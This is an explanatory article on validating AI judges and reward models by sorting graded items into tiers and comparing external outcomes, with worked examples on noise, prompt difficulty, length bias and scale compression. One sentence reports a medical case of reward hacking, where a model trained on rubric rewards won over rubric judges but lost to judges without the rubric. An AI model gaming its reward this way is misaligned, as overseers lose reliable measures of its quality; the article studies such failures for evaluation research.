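# Testing whether the grades given by AI judges and reward models are really ordered

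## What a grade claims, and how sorting into tiers can test it

An AI judge is a large language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) that grades work such as another model's answers, a pupil's essay, a research proposal or a list of stocks. Human experts are slow and expensive, and much of what chatbots write has no answer key, so developers now leave a great deal of grading to AI judges. According to *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), most judges either pick the better of two answers or give a single answer a number based on criteria written beforehand. People assume that an answer graded 5 is better than one graded 4, but checking this requires evidence from outside the judge.

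The written criteria are called the rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational testing. With some rubrics the judge gives one overall verdict, with others a separate mark for each quality, such as clarity or accuracy, and with others answers to a set of yes-or-no items. In Ragas, a toolkit for evaluating language models, the user writes a description of each level, typically 1 to 5, and the judge returns the level whose description fits best (Paramasivam and Rajkumar, *RubriX*, 2026). A rubric can be very short. One judge prompt in *Judging the Judges* (2026) has this scale: 1 = very poor, 2 = poor, 3 = neutral, 4 = good, 5 = excellent. The judge reads the question, the answer and a list of things a good answer should contain, and replies with one whole number.

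A reward model does a related job during training. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for how good the response is. Training then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Many reward models learn from pairs of answers in which people marked the one they preferred. They output a number like 1.7 or −0.4 with no description attached, and scores fitted to such comparisons have no natural zero or unit (Lyu and Thompson, *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, 2026). The reward can also come from a rubric. In Zhang and colleagues' version, a second model checks each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. A medical answer that names the right diagnosis (weight 3) and mentions the usual treatment (weight 1) but misses that the case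 is an emergency (weight 3) gets 4/7, or 0.57.

### Labels, ordered grades and equal steps

The digits 1 to 5 can carry different amounts of information. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by what one may do with their numbers. On a nominal scale the numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts, so one can count how many items carry each label and find the most common. On an ordinal scale the numbers also give an order, as with the hardness of minerals, so medians and percentiles make sense. An interval scale adds equal steps, as on a Celsius thermometer, and Stevens allows the mean only on scales with equal steps. His ratio scale adds a true zero, which a 1-to-5 rubric lacks. According to *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), the underlying principle is to use only statistics that stay the same when one legitimate numbering replaces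 another.

Which of two systems has the higher mean grade can depend on the numbers assigned to the grades, even when the order of the grades stays the same. Suppose system A gets grades 3, 3 and 3 on three answers, and system B gets 2, 3 and 5. B has the higher mean, 3.33 against 3. But suppose the real distance between "poor" (2) and "neutral" (3) is much larger than the other distances, so that 0, 1, 6, 7 and 8 would be fairer numbers for the five grades. Then A has the higher mean, 6 against 5. The medians tie under both numberings.

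Researchers have disputed for decades how much this matters. Stevens himself granted that averages of ordinal data are often useful, and thought them wrong only to the extent that the steps are unequal. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that users of his scheme never answered its early critics and ignore much later work in data analysis. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), a paper on research into human-computer interaction, reports that researchers still disagree about averaging several questionnaire items into one score, but that most agree a single item should not go into a model that assumes equal steps. A judge's overall grade is a single item, yet leaderboards average such grades. Katoch, Selby and colleagues criticise this practice in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026), and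 their own statistical model allows uneven distances between the thresholds that separate neighbouring grades. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) also treats its judge's scores as ordinal.

The difference between labels and ordered grades also matters to people who train judges. Paramasivam and Rajkumar's judge gives a probability to every level of the rubric. The usual training penalty, cross-entropy, treats the levels as labels because it depends only on the probability of the correct one. When the right grade is 5, it penalizes a confident 1 as much as an equally confident 4. Paramasivam and Rajkumar add another penalty, the ranked probability score, which compares cumulative probabilities and so takes account of distance along the scale. With five levels and a true grade of 5, this penalty is 0.25 for predicting 4 with certainty and 1 for predicting 1 with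 certainty.

### From stocks to graded answers

Investors have a similar problem. An analyst or a formula gives every stock a score, and investors need to find out whether the score predicts returns, meaning the percentage gain or loss over some period. The popular method is to sort the stocks by score, divide them into groups and compare the groups' average returns. *Characteristic-Sorted Portfolios* (2018) formalizes this method.

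*Cross-Stock Predictability via LLM-Augmented Semantic Networks* (2026) uses a typical method. On each date, all the stocks are sorted by score and divided into five groups of equal size. An investor buys the group with the highest scores and sells the group with the lowest scores short, which means borrowing the shares, selling them, and buying them back later to return them. The short seller gains if the price has dropped in the meantime. The return of this long-short portfolio is the top group's return minus the bottom group's.

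Suppose the top group of stocks gains 2% in a month and the bottom group gains 0.5%. An investor who buys $100 of the top group and sells short $100 of the bottom group makes $2 on the first, loses 50 cents on the second, and ends up with a profit of $1.50. If every stock had done ten percentage points worse, the investor would have lost $8 on the top group and made $9.50 on the bottom group, for the same $1.50 profit. Combining the two positions cancels any movement shared equally by all stocks and leaves the difference in returns associated with the score.

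Researchers have run this on scores from language models. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) describes a monthly strategy of buying the five stocks in Spain's IBEX-35 index with the highest model scores and shorting the five with the lowest. Over ten months, the strategy earned an average excess return of 0.35% a month with naive prompts like "which stocks should I buy?", statistically no different from zero. It earned 3.04% a month with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, though that figure deserves some caution because ten months is a short record for a portfolio of ten stocks.

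With graded answers, tiers replace the groups of stocks and outcomes replace the returns. A tier is all the items that received the same grade. Reward model scores rarely repeat exactly, so for a reward model a tier is all the items whose scores fall in the same band. An outcome is something observed about each item independently of the judge.

Suppose a model writes 2,000 programs, each for a different prompt, and a judge grades them from 1 to 5 on the short rubric above. Somebody then runs every program on hidden tests, which neither the model nor the judge has seen, and records whether it passes.

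| Grade | Answers | Passes | Pass rate | Change from the grade below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 18 | 30% | – |
| 2 | 140 | 56 | 40% | +10 points |
| 3 | 300 | 165 | 55% | +15 points |
| 4 | 900 | 558 | 62% | +7 points |
| 5 | 600 | 360 | 60% | −2 points |

The pass rates, read from the lowest grade to the highest, are the outcome profile: 30, 40, 55, 62, 60. The top-minus-bottom spread is the highest tier's mean outcome minus the lowest tier's, here 60 − 30 = 30 points, and it is the counterpart of the long-short return. Each figure in the last column is an adjacent spread, the mean outcome of one tier minus that of the tier just below it. Writing μₖ for the mean outcome of grade k, the two are connected by simple addition:

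μ₅ − μ₁ = (μ₂ − μ₁) + (μ₃ − μ₂) + (μ₄ − μ₃) + (μ₅ − μ₄) = 10 + 15 + 7 − 2 = 30.

So a large total can hide a step that goes the wrong way, as it does in the table, where programs graded "excellent" pass slightly less often than programs graded "good". It would take a formal test to tell whether this two-point drop is more than luck, but nothing in the table shows that programs with the top grade are better than those with grade 4.

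The analogy with stocks is imperfect. Bad answers can't be sold short, so only the subtraction carries over. Stock groups are also equal in size by design, while a judge's tiers can differ widely. With 900 programs in a middle tier and 60 in the bottom one, the bottom of the profile is much less certain than the middle.

However, the method assumes very little about the grades. It uses them only for sorting and averages the outcomes, which is safe because a pass rate is just passes divided by programs. The dispute over averaging ordinal grades therefore doesn't apply to it, though the profile does provide some data relevant to that dispute. At face value, the four steps in the table correspond to pass-rate differences of 10, 15, 7 and −2 points, which are hard to reconcile with equal spacing, at least for this outcome.

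### Three claims about order

People who call a judge's grades "ordered" may mean any of three things. One is that outcomes are better at the top than at the bottom, so the top-minus-bottom spread is above zero. Another is that outcomes tend to rise with the grade, so grade and outcome are positively correlated over all the items. The most demanding is that the grades are strictly ordered, meaning that outcomes rise at every step and every adjacent spread is above zero. The invented judge's grades meet the first two claims but, on the raw figures, fail the third.

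Real stock returns show the same pattern. Patton and Timmermann (2010), in *Monotonicity in asset returns*, examined American stocks sorted into tenths by their performance over the previous twelve months. Between July 1963 and December 2006, the weakest tenth went on to earn 0.18% a month and the strongest 1.65%. That spread of 1.47 points was the largest among the eight characteristics they studied, yet the average return fell from 0.90% in the fourth tenth to 0.80% in the fifth. Patton and Timmermann conclude that comparing the two ends cannot establish that returns rise at every step. Romano and Wolf (2013) criticise their test but agree that a claim of strict increase requires examining the whole range.

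Strict order guarantees the other two claims, because if returns rise at every step between tiers, they also rise overall. The weaker claims guarantee less than one might expect, even about each other. In *Quant-Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which language models build trading strategies, returns formed a hump for six of nine models. The second or third tenth of stocks by score earned the most, returns declined toward the top tenth, and the top and bottom tenths earned nearly the same. One of the six, GLM, still had a slightly positive average rank correlation between scores and returns (0.046), but its portfolio lost 7.8% a year. The portfolio held only the highest-scored stocks, which were on the falling side of the hump.

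### Which use needs which claim

A positive top-minus-bottom spread is enough to show that a score carries some information, but most uses of grades require more than that.

A pass mark only requires that programs graded at or above it do better, as a group, than those graded below it. If a company ships every program graded 4 or 5, 61.2% of the 1,500 shipped programs pass the hidden tests, compared with 47.8% of the 500 it holds back. The pass rate falls from grade 4 to grade 5, but this does no harm because the company ships both. If it raised the mark to 5, it would discard the 900 programs graded 4 and ship a batch with a slightly lower pass rate.

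Using a pass mark also requires scores at the right level, which correct ordering doesn't guarantee. Lyu and Thompson imagine a worker who rates five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 on a nine-point scale where 7 means usable, and a judge that rates the same five 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The order is identical, but the worker would use three of the summaries and the judge would pass none. In their data, 33 judge set-ups all ordered workplace answers better than chance, but the share they rated acceptable ran from 3.0% to 97.9%. Workers with experience in the occupations accepted 61.1%. One judge, GPT-OSS-120B, was within 0.12 points of the workers' mean score but still missed their acceptance share by 17.3 percentage points, because its scores bunched near the pass mark. *Dear Algo* (2026) therefore treats the threshold as part of what one validates, along with the model, prompt, rubric, scale and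 decoding settings, so evidence for one pass mark does not transfer to another.

Picking the best of several answers to the same prompt depends on how the judge orders those answers, especially at the top, and not on the level of the grades. A judge could grade every answer 1 or 2 and still choose well if only the best answer got a 2. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this kind of selection on 5,000 prompts with four candidate answers each. The judge's scores had a respectable correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings over all answers, but choosing by score captured only 21.0% of what a perfect chooser would have gained over random choice. The table of 2,000 programs cannot show whether a judge is good at this kind of selection, because it has only one answer per prompt.

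Training on a reward gives the most weight to answers at the top of the scale. In the standard set-up analysed by Zhang and colleagues, ideal training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β controls how far the model may drift from its starting point. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, an answer with reward 1.0 gets a boost about 2.7 times that of an answer with reward 0.9, and about 148 times that of one with reward 0.5, so the sizes of the gaps between rewards matter as well as their order. Assuming that quality is spread evenly over the range, Zhang and colleagues calculate that a reward that ranks only the best tenth of answers correctly can get close to the ideal at moderate drift, while one that reverses the order at the top looks fine at first but ruins the model as training continues. By that reasoning,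 confusing the order of 4s and 5s is about the most harmful mistake the invented judge could make.

The order must also hold for the new answers that training produces. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a medical case where it probably did not hold. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges of the same class without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

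A benchmark average requires the most of the grades, because each step up the scale must be worth roughly the same. Landesberg allows that an overall correlation can be an adequate check when the only aim is to compare models over many prompts. But Lyu and Thompson show that stretching and shifting the scores within each task can move the task averages anywhere without changing the order of any pair of answers in that task. The invented judge's mean grade is 3.92. If a new version of the model moved 100 programs from grade 4 to grade 5, and each tier kept its pass rate, the mean would rise by 0.05 but about two fewer programs would pass. Moving 100 programs from grade 2 to grade 3 would also raise the mean by 0.05, but about fifteen more programs would pass.

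## Choose an outcome and compare like with like

In the example of the 2,000 programs, we assumed that the hidden tests were a good choice of outcome and that the tiers differed only in the quality of the programs. If either assumption is wrong, an outcome profile can rise at every step even when the grades carry no information about which answers are better.

### What an outcome has to be

The outcome should come from a source other than the judge, and whoever records it should not know the grades. It should also matter to the decision that the grades will inform, and be reliable enough to show differences between tiers.

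Independence matters because a judge repeats its mistakes. If it overrates confident prose, it will probably do so on a second reading too, and its second set of grades will rise with its first. *Autorubric* (2026) makes the standard point that a measure can be reliable, giving the same result every time, without being valid. An outcome profile tests criterion validity, which means that scores correspond to some external measure. The gap between reliability and validity can be large. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges on texts with small edits, some affecting only the style and some the content. The judges scored 0.945 for holding steady when only the style changed, but 0.319 for responding when the content did.

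Statistics that need no outside labels have this problem too. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-item checklists. A common reliability coefficient was 0.5223 when computed from its verdicts and 0.5231 when computed from the correct ones. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.72%, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved the coefficient anywhere from 0.01 to 0.68. The 0.52 therefore mostly reflects the answers rather than the judge.

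Human ratings can also lose their independence, for instance when people see the judge's grade before rating an answer. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), three psychologists scored 100 records of AI agents at work without knowing which model had produced each one or what grade the judge had given it. But they used the judge's rubric, so their agreement with the judge can't show that the rubric rewards the right things. *APeB* (2026), a benchmark for personalised AI agents, raises this objection to human agreement in general and instead compares rubric scores with task success. Models with higher success rates also had higher rubric scores. However, the comparison uses one average per model, so it doesn't show that a higher-scored answer is more likely to succeed than a lower-scored one.

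### The usual candidates, from strongest to weakest

| Outcome | What a rising profile can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Higher-graded programs more often do what the tests check | Whether they are readable, secure or correct in untested cases |
| Task completion | Higher-graded work more often gets the job done | Whether the work was better or the task easier |
| Later events, such as citations or returns | The grade predicts something people care about | How much is due to quality, and how much to luck or fashion |
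| Expert ratings | The grades follow expert opinion | Whether the experts are right |
| Another model's grades | Two models tend to agree | Whether either is right |

This order is a rule of thumb, and some decisions call for a different one. A fund that wants to make money must eventually look at returns, however noisy they are. Chang, Zhu and Chen (2026) point out in *ValueBlindBench* that an investment thesis may look wrong for two quarters and prove right over five years, while a short-term trade can make money by accident.

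Expert ratings arrive sooner but depend on who gives them. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), for 30% of items, the decision to allow or suppress the item based on one person's rating differed from the decision implied by the whole population of raters. Averaging several raters helps with that kind of error, but not with mistakes that all the raters share.

Another model's grades come last mainly because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges made such similar errors that the panel carried about as much information as two independent judges. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike. The problem is worse when a model grades itself. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) had GPT-4o-mini judge its own programs and checked the results with unit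 tests. Its scores were too high by 0.065 on a scale from 0 to 1, even after a correction fitted to another system's programs. A stronger model's grades can still help find disagreements worth having a person check.

### How noise shrinks the spreads

Suppose hidden tests sometimes fail a good program or pass a bad one. Epidemiologists have the same trouble with imperfect diagnoses, and they describe it with two numbers. Sensitivity (Se) is here the share of good programs that the tests pass, and specificity (Sp) is the share of bad programs that they fail. If a proportion p of a tier's programs is really good, the expected pass rate is

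Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p).

Subtracting one tier's rate from another's gives

observed spread = (Se + Sp − 1) × true spread.

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, every spread shrinks to 0.7 of its true size. A true top-minus-bottom spread of 30 points would appear as 21, and an adjacent spread of 7 points as 4.9. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains how to recover the true rates from the observed ones when both error rates are known.

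Test errors shrink each spread but keep its direction if they are equally common in every tier and the tests do better than chance. If errors are more common in some tiers than in others, they can also reverse the direction. For example, if the judge happened to like unconventional programs, tests that wrongly fail such programs would lower the top tier's results most, and could make a real improvement look like a decline.

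Smaller spreads also take more data to detect. *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records to Measure Goals-of-Care* gives figures for a clinical trial with 2,512 patients. With a perfect outcome measure, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5.4 percentage points. When sensitivity and specificity were both 80%, the smallest detectable difference was considerably larger, though still under 10 points.

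Random error in numerical ratings doesn't change the expected difference between two tiers, but it increases the scatter around each mean, so the difference is smaller relative to the scatter. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) reports a reliability of 0.73 for the average of three human ratings in HelpSteer2, a public collection of rated answers. If 73% of the variance in ratings reflects real differences in quality, a gap of one standard deviation in quality appears as a gap of √0.73, or about 0.85, of a standard deviation in the ratings.

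### When only the best-graded items get an outcome

Companies often learn the outcomes of only the answers they used. If the company in the earlier example ships the programs graded 4 and 5 and never tests the rest, its outcome profile has two points, 62% and 60%, and lacks the three steps where the grades worked well. The correlation between grade and passing is 0.12 over all 2,000 programs but −0.02 over the 1,500 shipped ones. Someone with only the second figure might conclude that the judge is useless, when its grades kept out many bad programs. Psychologists call this range restriction, and Zhu's simulations show it. The coefficient fell toward zero as the answers became more alike, although the judge's error rate stayed the same.

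The remedy is to collect outcomes for a random sample from every tier, including tiers nobody intends to use. Small tiers need a larger share of their items sampled, which doesn't bias the comparison because each tier's mean is calculated separately. The overall sample can still be modest. With reference labels for a random tenth of the 5,000 prompts, Landesberg estimated that choosing by score had captured 23.2% of the possible gain (95% interval 17.3% to 29.1%), against 21.0% with all the labels. Labelling mainly the prompts on which the judge seemed least sure was worse than labelling at random, and doubled the variance of the estimate with half the full number of labels.

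Outcomes from one system may not apply to another. Landesberg and Narayan used one model's answers to fit the relation between judge scores and reference scores. The relation held on average for three other set-ups, but its predictions for a deliberately unhelpful one were 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. They recommend checking 50 to 200 labelled answers from each new system.

### How difficulty creates a false spread

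Suppose programs pass 80% of the time on easy prompts and 40% of the time on hard ones, whatever grade the judge gives them. The judge tends to give higher grades to programs written for easy prompts, perhaps because those programs look tidier. Easy prompts account for 80 of 100 programs graded 5, but only 20 of 100 programs graded 3.

| | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
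| Grade 5 | 64 of 80 pass (80%) | 8 of 20 pass (40%) | 72% |
| Grade 3 | 16 of 20 pass (80%) | 32 of 80 pass (40%) | 48% |

The pooled spread is 24 points, but the spread is zero within either kind of prompt. A user with several programs for the same prompt would gain nothing from picking the one with the highest grade.

Prompt difficulty can also hide a real difference between grades. Suppose instead that responses graded 5 pass 85% of the time on easy prompts and 45% on hard ones, while responses graded 3 pass 75% and 35% of the time, so a 5 is ten percentage points better at either difficulty. If the judge is lenient on hard prompts, and 80% of its 5s are on hard prompts while 80% of its 3s are on easy ones, the pooled pass rates are 53% for grade 5 and 67% for grade 3. The judge then appears to have the order backwards.

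Investors have this problem with industries. A score that favours technology companies will look good in any year when technology shares rise, even if it doesn't separate good technology companies from bad ones. An investor can instead rank stocks by score within each industry, then buy the highest-scored and short the lowest-scored in each. Industry-wide movements then cancel, just as market-wide movements do in an ordinary long-short portfolio.

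For graded answers, the prompt takes the place of the industry. One collects several answers to each prompt and subtracts their mean outcome from each answer's outcome. Suppose four programs written for one prompt have grades 5, 5, 4 and 3, and the first and third pass. Their mean outcome is 0.5, so the differences are +0.5, −0.5, +0.5 and −0.5. Averaging these differences by tier over many prompts gives an outcome profile with the effect of prompt difficulty removed. In the table above, subtracting the mean outcomes, 0.8 on easy prompts and 0.4 on hard ones, leaves both tiers at zero.

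This calculation understates real spreads because each mean includes the answers being compared, and a prompt whose answers all have the same grade contributes only zeros. A cleaner way to measure the spread between adjacent grades, such as 4 and 5, is to take the prompts that have both, subtract the mean outcome of the 4s from that of the 5s in each prompt, and average the differences over prompts. Computing a within-prompt correlation requires subtracting each prompt's mean grade from its grades as well as its mean outcome from its outcomes.

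None of this is possible with only one answer per prompt. The next best option is to group prompts by known difficulty, or to generate a few more answers to each prompt and use their pass rate to measure its difficulty.

### Length needs more care

Answer length can also produce a false spread if the judge gives long answers higher grades and long answers do better for some unrelated reason. As with difficulty, one can sort the answers into bands, this time by word count, then compute each adjacent spread within a band and average over the bands. If the spreads vanish, sorting the answers by word count would have worked about as well as using the judge's grades.

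An answer can't change the difficulty of its prompt, but a longer answer may be better because it contains more. If so, comparing only answers of equal length removes some of the quality differences that the judge graded correctly.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that you can't tell from the judge's verdicts alone which case applies. In their model, the judge compares answers by an apparent quality θ + cx, where θ is true quality, x indicates whether the answer is elaborate, and c is the judge's bias toward elaborate answers. If you add δx to every answer's true quality and subtract δ from c, for any number δ, every answer's apparent quality stays the same. A judge strongly biased toward elaborate answers would therefore give the same verdicts as one that correctly rates them as better. In 48 sets of real comparisons, every value of c fitted the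 data equally well, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons made no difference.

A few trusted labels can show whether a correction for length helps, and writing the same content at two lengths gives an estimate of the bias itself. Xu and colleagues found that, with correction, the share of the truly best items that five inexpensive judges identified rose by 20 to 32 percentage points. Correction made no difference for the most capable models, and it made results worse on two datasets where longer items tended to be better. It is safest to report an outcome profile both with and without length bands, because the right answer lies somewhere between the two if length is partly a bias and partly a merit.

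### An experiment with four answers per prompt

Landesberg's best-of-four experiment shows how much it can matter to compare answers within a prompt. It used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. Each prompt had four ordinary answers: two from the same set-up of Llama 3.3 70B, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger Llama model. According to the paper, GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness.

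Within prompts, the correlation between the judge's scores and the reference labels was only 0.27, compared with 0.47 over all the answers. To see where the difference comes from, write each score as a prompt mean plus a deviation:

score = mean score for the prompt + deviation of this answer.

The reference label can be split in the same way. The prompt means accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels, so most of the variation in both was between prompts. The within-prompt part contributes 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or about 0.06, to the overall correlation. The other 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts had good answers on average, which doesn't help in choosing between four answers to one prompt.

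Ties made the choice harder still. Although the scale had 101 possible values, the judge used only about 20 of them, and 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt received equal scores. The reference labels tied on 16%. On 99% of prompts, the highest-scored answer shared its score with at least one other, so chance usually had to decide. Choosing by score found the best answer 31.6% of the time, where picking at random would find it about 25% of the time. (Asking the judge to compare two answers directly did much better on matched pairs.)

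Including bad answers makes a judge look better at ranking ordinary answers than it is. Each prompt also had a fifth, deliberately unhelpful answer, which Landesberg left out of the main analysis. Including it raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share of the gain captured from 21.0% to 67.2%, but the judge was no better at telling the four ordinary answers apart. A like-with-like comparison therefore needs comparable answers as well as comparable prompts.

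The reference label is the weak point of the experiment. Landesberg describes it as a score between 0 and 1 stored with the released data, uses it unchanged, and acknowledges that it is only a proxy for true quality. It isn't an observed event, and Landesberg doesn't say who or what produced it. The earlier paper by Landesberg and Narayan appears to use the same prompts and five set-ups. In that paper, the reference label was a score from 0 to 100 given by GPT-5 and rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the judge was a much smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano. If the stored label is that score, the 0.47 measures agreement between two models' grades, and a model's grade is the weakest kind of outcome in the ranking above.

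A smaller check in the same paper avoids this doubt. It used 512 mathematics prompts with 32 answers each, labelled correct or incorrect. The correlation was 0.38 overall and 0.30 within prompts, and choosing by score captured 30% of the possible gain. The gap between the two correlations was smaller here, as expected, because only 30% of the variance in correctness lay between prompts. The main point therefore seems to hold with a real outcome, though the size of the effect depends heavily on the mix of prompts.

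### When to leave the prompt means in

Subtracting prompt means is right for choosing between answers to the same prompt, but it can be wrong for other decisions. Someone filtering a large pool of answers for training data often compares answers to different prompts, so it is useful to know when one prompt's answers are all good and another's are all poor.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on 378 prompts, each with four answers that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six reward models scored the answers, and the researchers kept the 30% that each model scored highest across all prompts. The mean rating of the kept answers was between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then adjusted each score by subtracting the mean score of twelve other answers to the same prompt. This left the order within every prompt unchanged, but the mean rating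 of the kept answers fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. It also fell for two Claude judges.

These reward models were only partly right about the differences between prompts. Such differences accounted for 45% to 65% of the variance in scores for each of the 18 models tested on this dataset, compared with 26% for the human ratings. On HelpSteer2, where the human ratings had almost no prompt-level differences, these differences still accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in the six reward models' scores. A pooled profile can therefore contain both real and spurious information about prompts.

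In the example of easy and hard prompts, a company that kept only the programs graded 5 would see 72% of them pass. But that rate would come from keeping programs written for the easy prompts, and it would drop if users started sending harder ones. A pooled profile is suitable for filtering a pool as long as the mix of prompts stays the same. Choosing between answers to the same prompt requires a within-prompt profile.

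### While the outcome is still unknown

Sometimes people must act on grades months or years before any outcome exists. Chang and colleagues designed ValueBlindBench for this situation. Four language models made 1,000 cryptocurrency trading decisions and wrote a rationale for each. Three judges (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) then graded the rationales from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Before collecting the data, the researchers fixed the rules for what they could claim.

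The first check was whether the judges agreed, measured by weighted kappa. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and the weighting counts a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. The rules allowed a headline claim at 0.4 or above and no ranking at all below 0.2. Reported alone, the overall kappa of 0.72 would have hidden a failure on one quality, awareness of the portfolio's constraints, where kappa was only 0.20.

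They also tested whether the ranking of the four models depended on any one judge. Claude's rationales came first with every judge, and still did when Claude's own grades were left out. Without those grades, however, the other three places changed so much that the rank correlation with the full ranking was 0.2. A fourth judge from another company, DeepSeek, scored two of those three models 0.04 points apart, with an interval that included zero. The researchers called the lower three places a tie.

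The most informative check used 100 planted rationales of known quality. Fifty were long, confident and wrong, and the judges rightly scored them low, at an average of 1.44 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.35 for the ordinary rationales. The other fifty were correct but very short, at most 60 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and averaged 1.54. The judges therefore scored correct but terse reasoning 2.81 points below the ordinary rationales and only 0.10 points above the long, wrong ones.

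Length alone probably doesn't explain the penalty. Chang and colleagues found that 84.4% of Gemini's ordinary rationales were also under 60 tokens, yet Gemini's mean grade was within 0.02 points of the means for GPT-5.5 and Qwen. Something else about the planted texts must have mattered, perhaps that they left out topics the rubric covers. The researchers say their data can't fully separate these explanations.

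Checks like these can rule a judge out but can't establish that its grades are ordered. Three judges with the same blind spot would agree, keep the same ranking when one is removed, and still be wrong about which trades make money.

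## Measure how much of the scale the judge uses

An outcome test only works if the grades differ. If a judge gives almost every program a 4, the other tiers will be too small to compare, and most pairs of programs will tie, so choosing between them will be random. A few quick checks show how much of the scale a judge uses, and several need only the grades.

### Checks that need only the grades

The simplest check is a histogram, a bar chart of how many items received each grade. Of the 2,000 programs, 3% received a 1, 7% a 2, 15% a 3, 45% a 4 and 30% a 5. So 75% received a 4 or a 5, and only 10% received a 1 or a 2.

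The tie rate is the probability that two items picked at random have the same grade. Both are 1s with probability 0.03 × 0.03, both are 2s with probability 0.07 × 0.07, and so on:

0.03² + 0.07² + 0.15² + 0.45² + 0.30² = 0.32.

Some ties are unavoidable on a short scale. On a five-point scale, a judge that used every grade equally often would still tie on 20% of pairs. If the grades are for choosing between answers to the same prompt, the tie rate should cover only pairs of answers that share a prompt. That rate can be much higher. It was 67% in Landesberg's best-of-four experiment, on a scale with 101 values.

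The effective number of grades expresses the same idea as a count. It uses the entropy of the grades, a measure of how evenly the items are spread over them. If pₖ is the share of items with grade k, then

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₅ ln p₅), and effective number = exp(entropy).

The effective number is 5 when all five grades are equally common and 1 when every item has the same grade. For the programs, the entropy is 1.30 and the effective number is about 3.7, so the grades are as varied as if the judge used 3.7 grades equally often. The effective number doesn't depend on which grades the judge uses. It is 2 for a judge that gives half the programs a 1 and half a 5, and also for a judge that splits them evenly between 4 and 5. The histogram shows this difference, so it is worth looking at too.

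None of these figures proves that a judge compresses its grades, because the items may really be similar in quality. Li, Qin and Sheng (2025), in *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input*, had Google's Gemini grade 246 articles from three leading information systems journals and concluded that its scores did a poor job of distinguishing between them. But the journals had already accepted all 246, so even a perfect judge would have given many of them similar grades. Likewise, the 75% of the 2,000 programs that received a 4 or a 5 may deserve those grades, though 39% of them fail the hidden tests, which is some reason to doubt it.

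### Checks against human grades

To tell whether a judge is compressing its grades or the items really are similar, people can grade a sample of the items on the same rubric. The two sets of grades can then be compared by standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely grades spread around their mean. The judge's grades for the programs have an SD of 1.0. If people's grades for the same programs had an SD of 1.25, the ratio of the judge's SD to theirs would be 0.8. In Lyu and Thompson's data, the ratio was 0.83 for GPT-OSS-120B, the judge whose scores bunched near the pass mark.

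A ratio below 1 suggests compression, but a ratio of 1 doesn't rule it out, because random errors also scatter a judge's grades. The slope of the judge's grades on the human grades avoids this problem. It measures how much the judge's average grade rises when the human grade rises by one, and

slope = correlation × (SD of judge's grades / SD of human grades).

With a correlation of 0.6, the slope in the example would be 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Random errors by the judge raise the SD ratio and lower the correlation, and the two effects cancel. But random errors by the human graders pull the slope below 1 even when the judge is perfect, which matters a great deal for the essay studies below.

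### Why squeezed scores can keep their order

Compression alone doesn't change the order of the grades. Suppose five answers have true qualities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge compresses these to 3.1, 3.4, 3.7, 4.0 and 4.3. All ten pairs are still in the right order. The same is true for any rule that always turns a higher number into a higher number.

Real judges can come close to this. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026), language models graded solutions to research-level mathematics problems, first from 1 to 10 and then from 0 to 7 with a different prompt. For both GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, the rank correlation between the judge's two sets of scores was about 0.96, after averaging 64 gradings of each solution.

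Squeezed scores cause trouble when something else happens to them, such as rounding. If the judge must answer in whole numbers, the five answers get 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4, and four of the ten pairs tie.

Random error does more damage, because it can reverse pairs as well as tie them. Suppose the judge's scores wobble with an SD of 0.5 each time it grades. When neighbouring answers are a full point apart, the worse one scores higher about 8% of the time. When compression has brought them to within 0.3 points, this happens about 34% of the time. (If the wobble shrank in proportion to the gaps, the rate would stay at 8%.)

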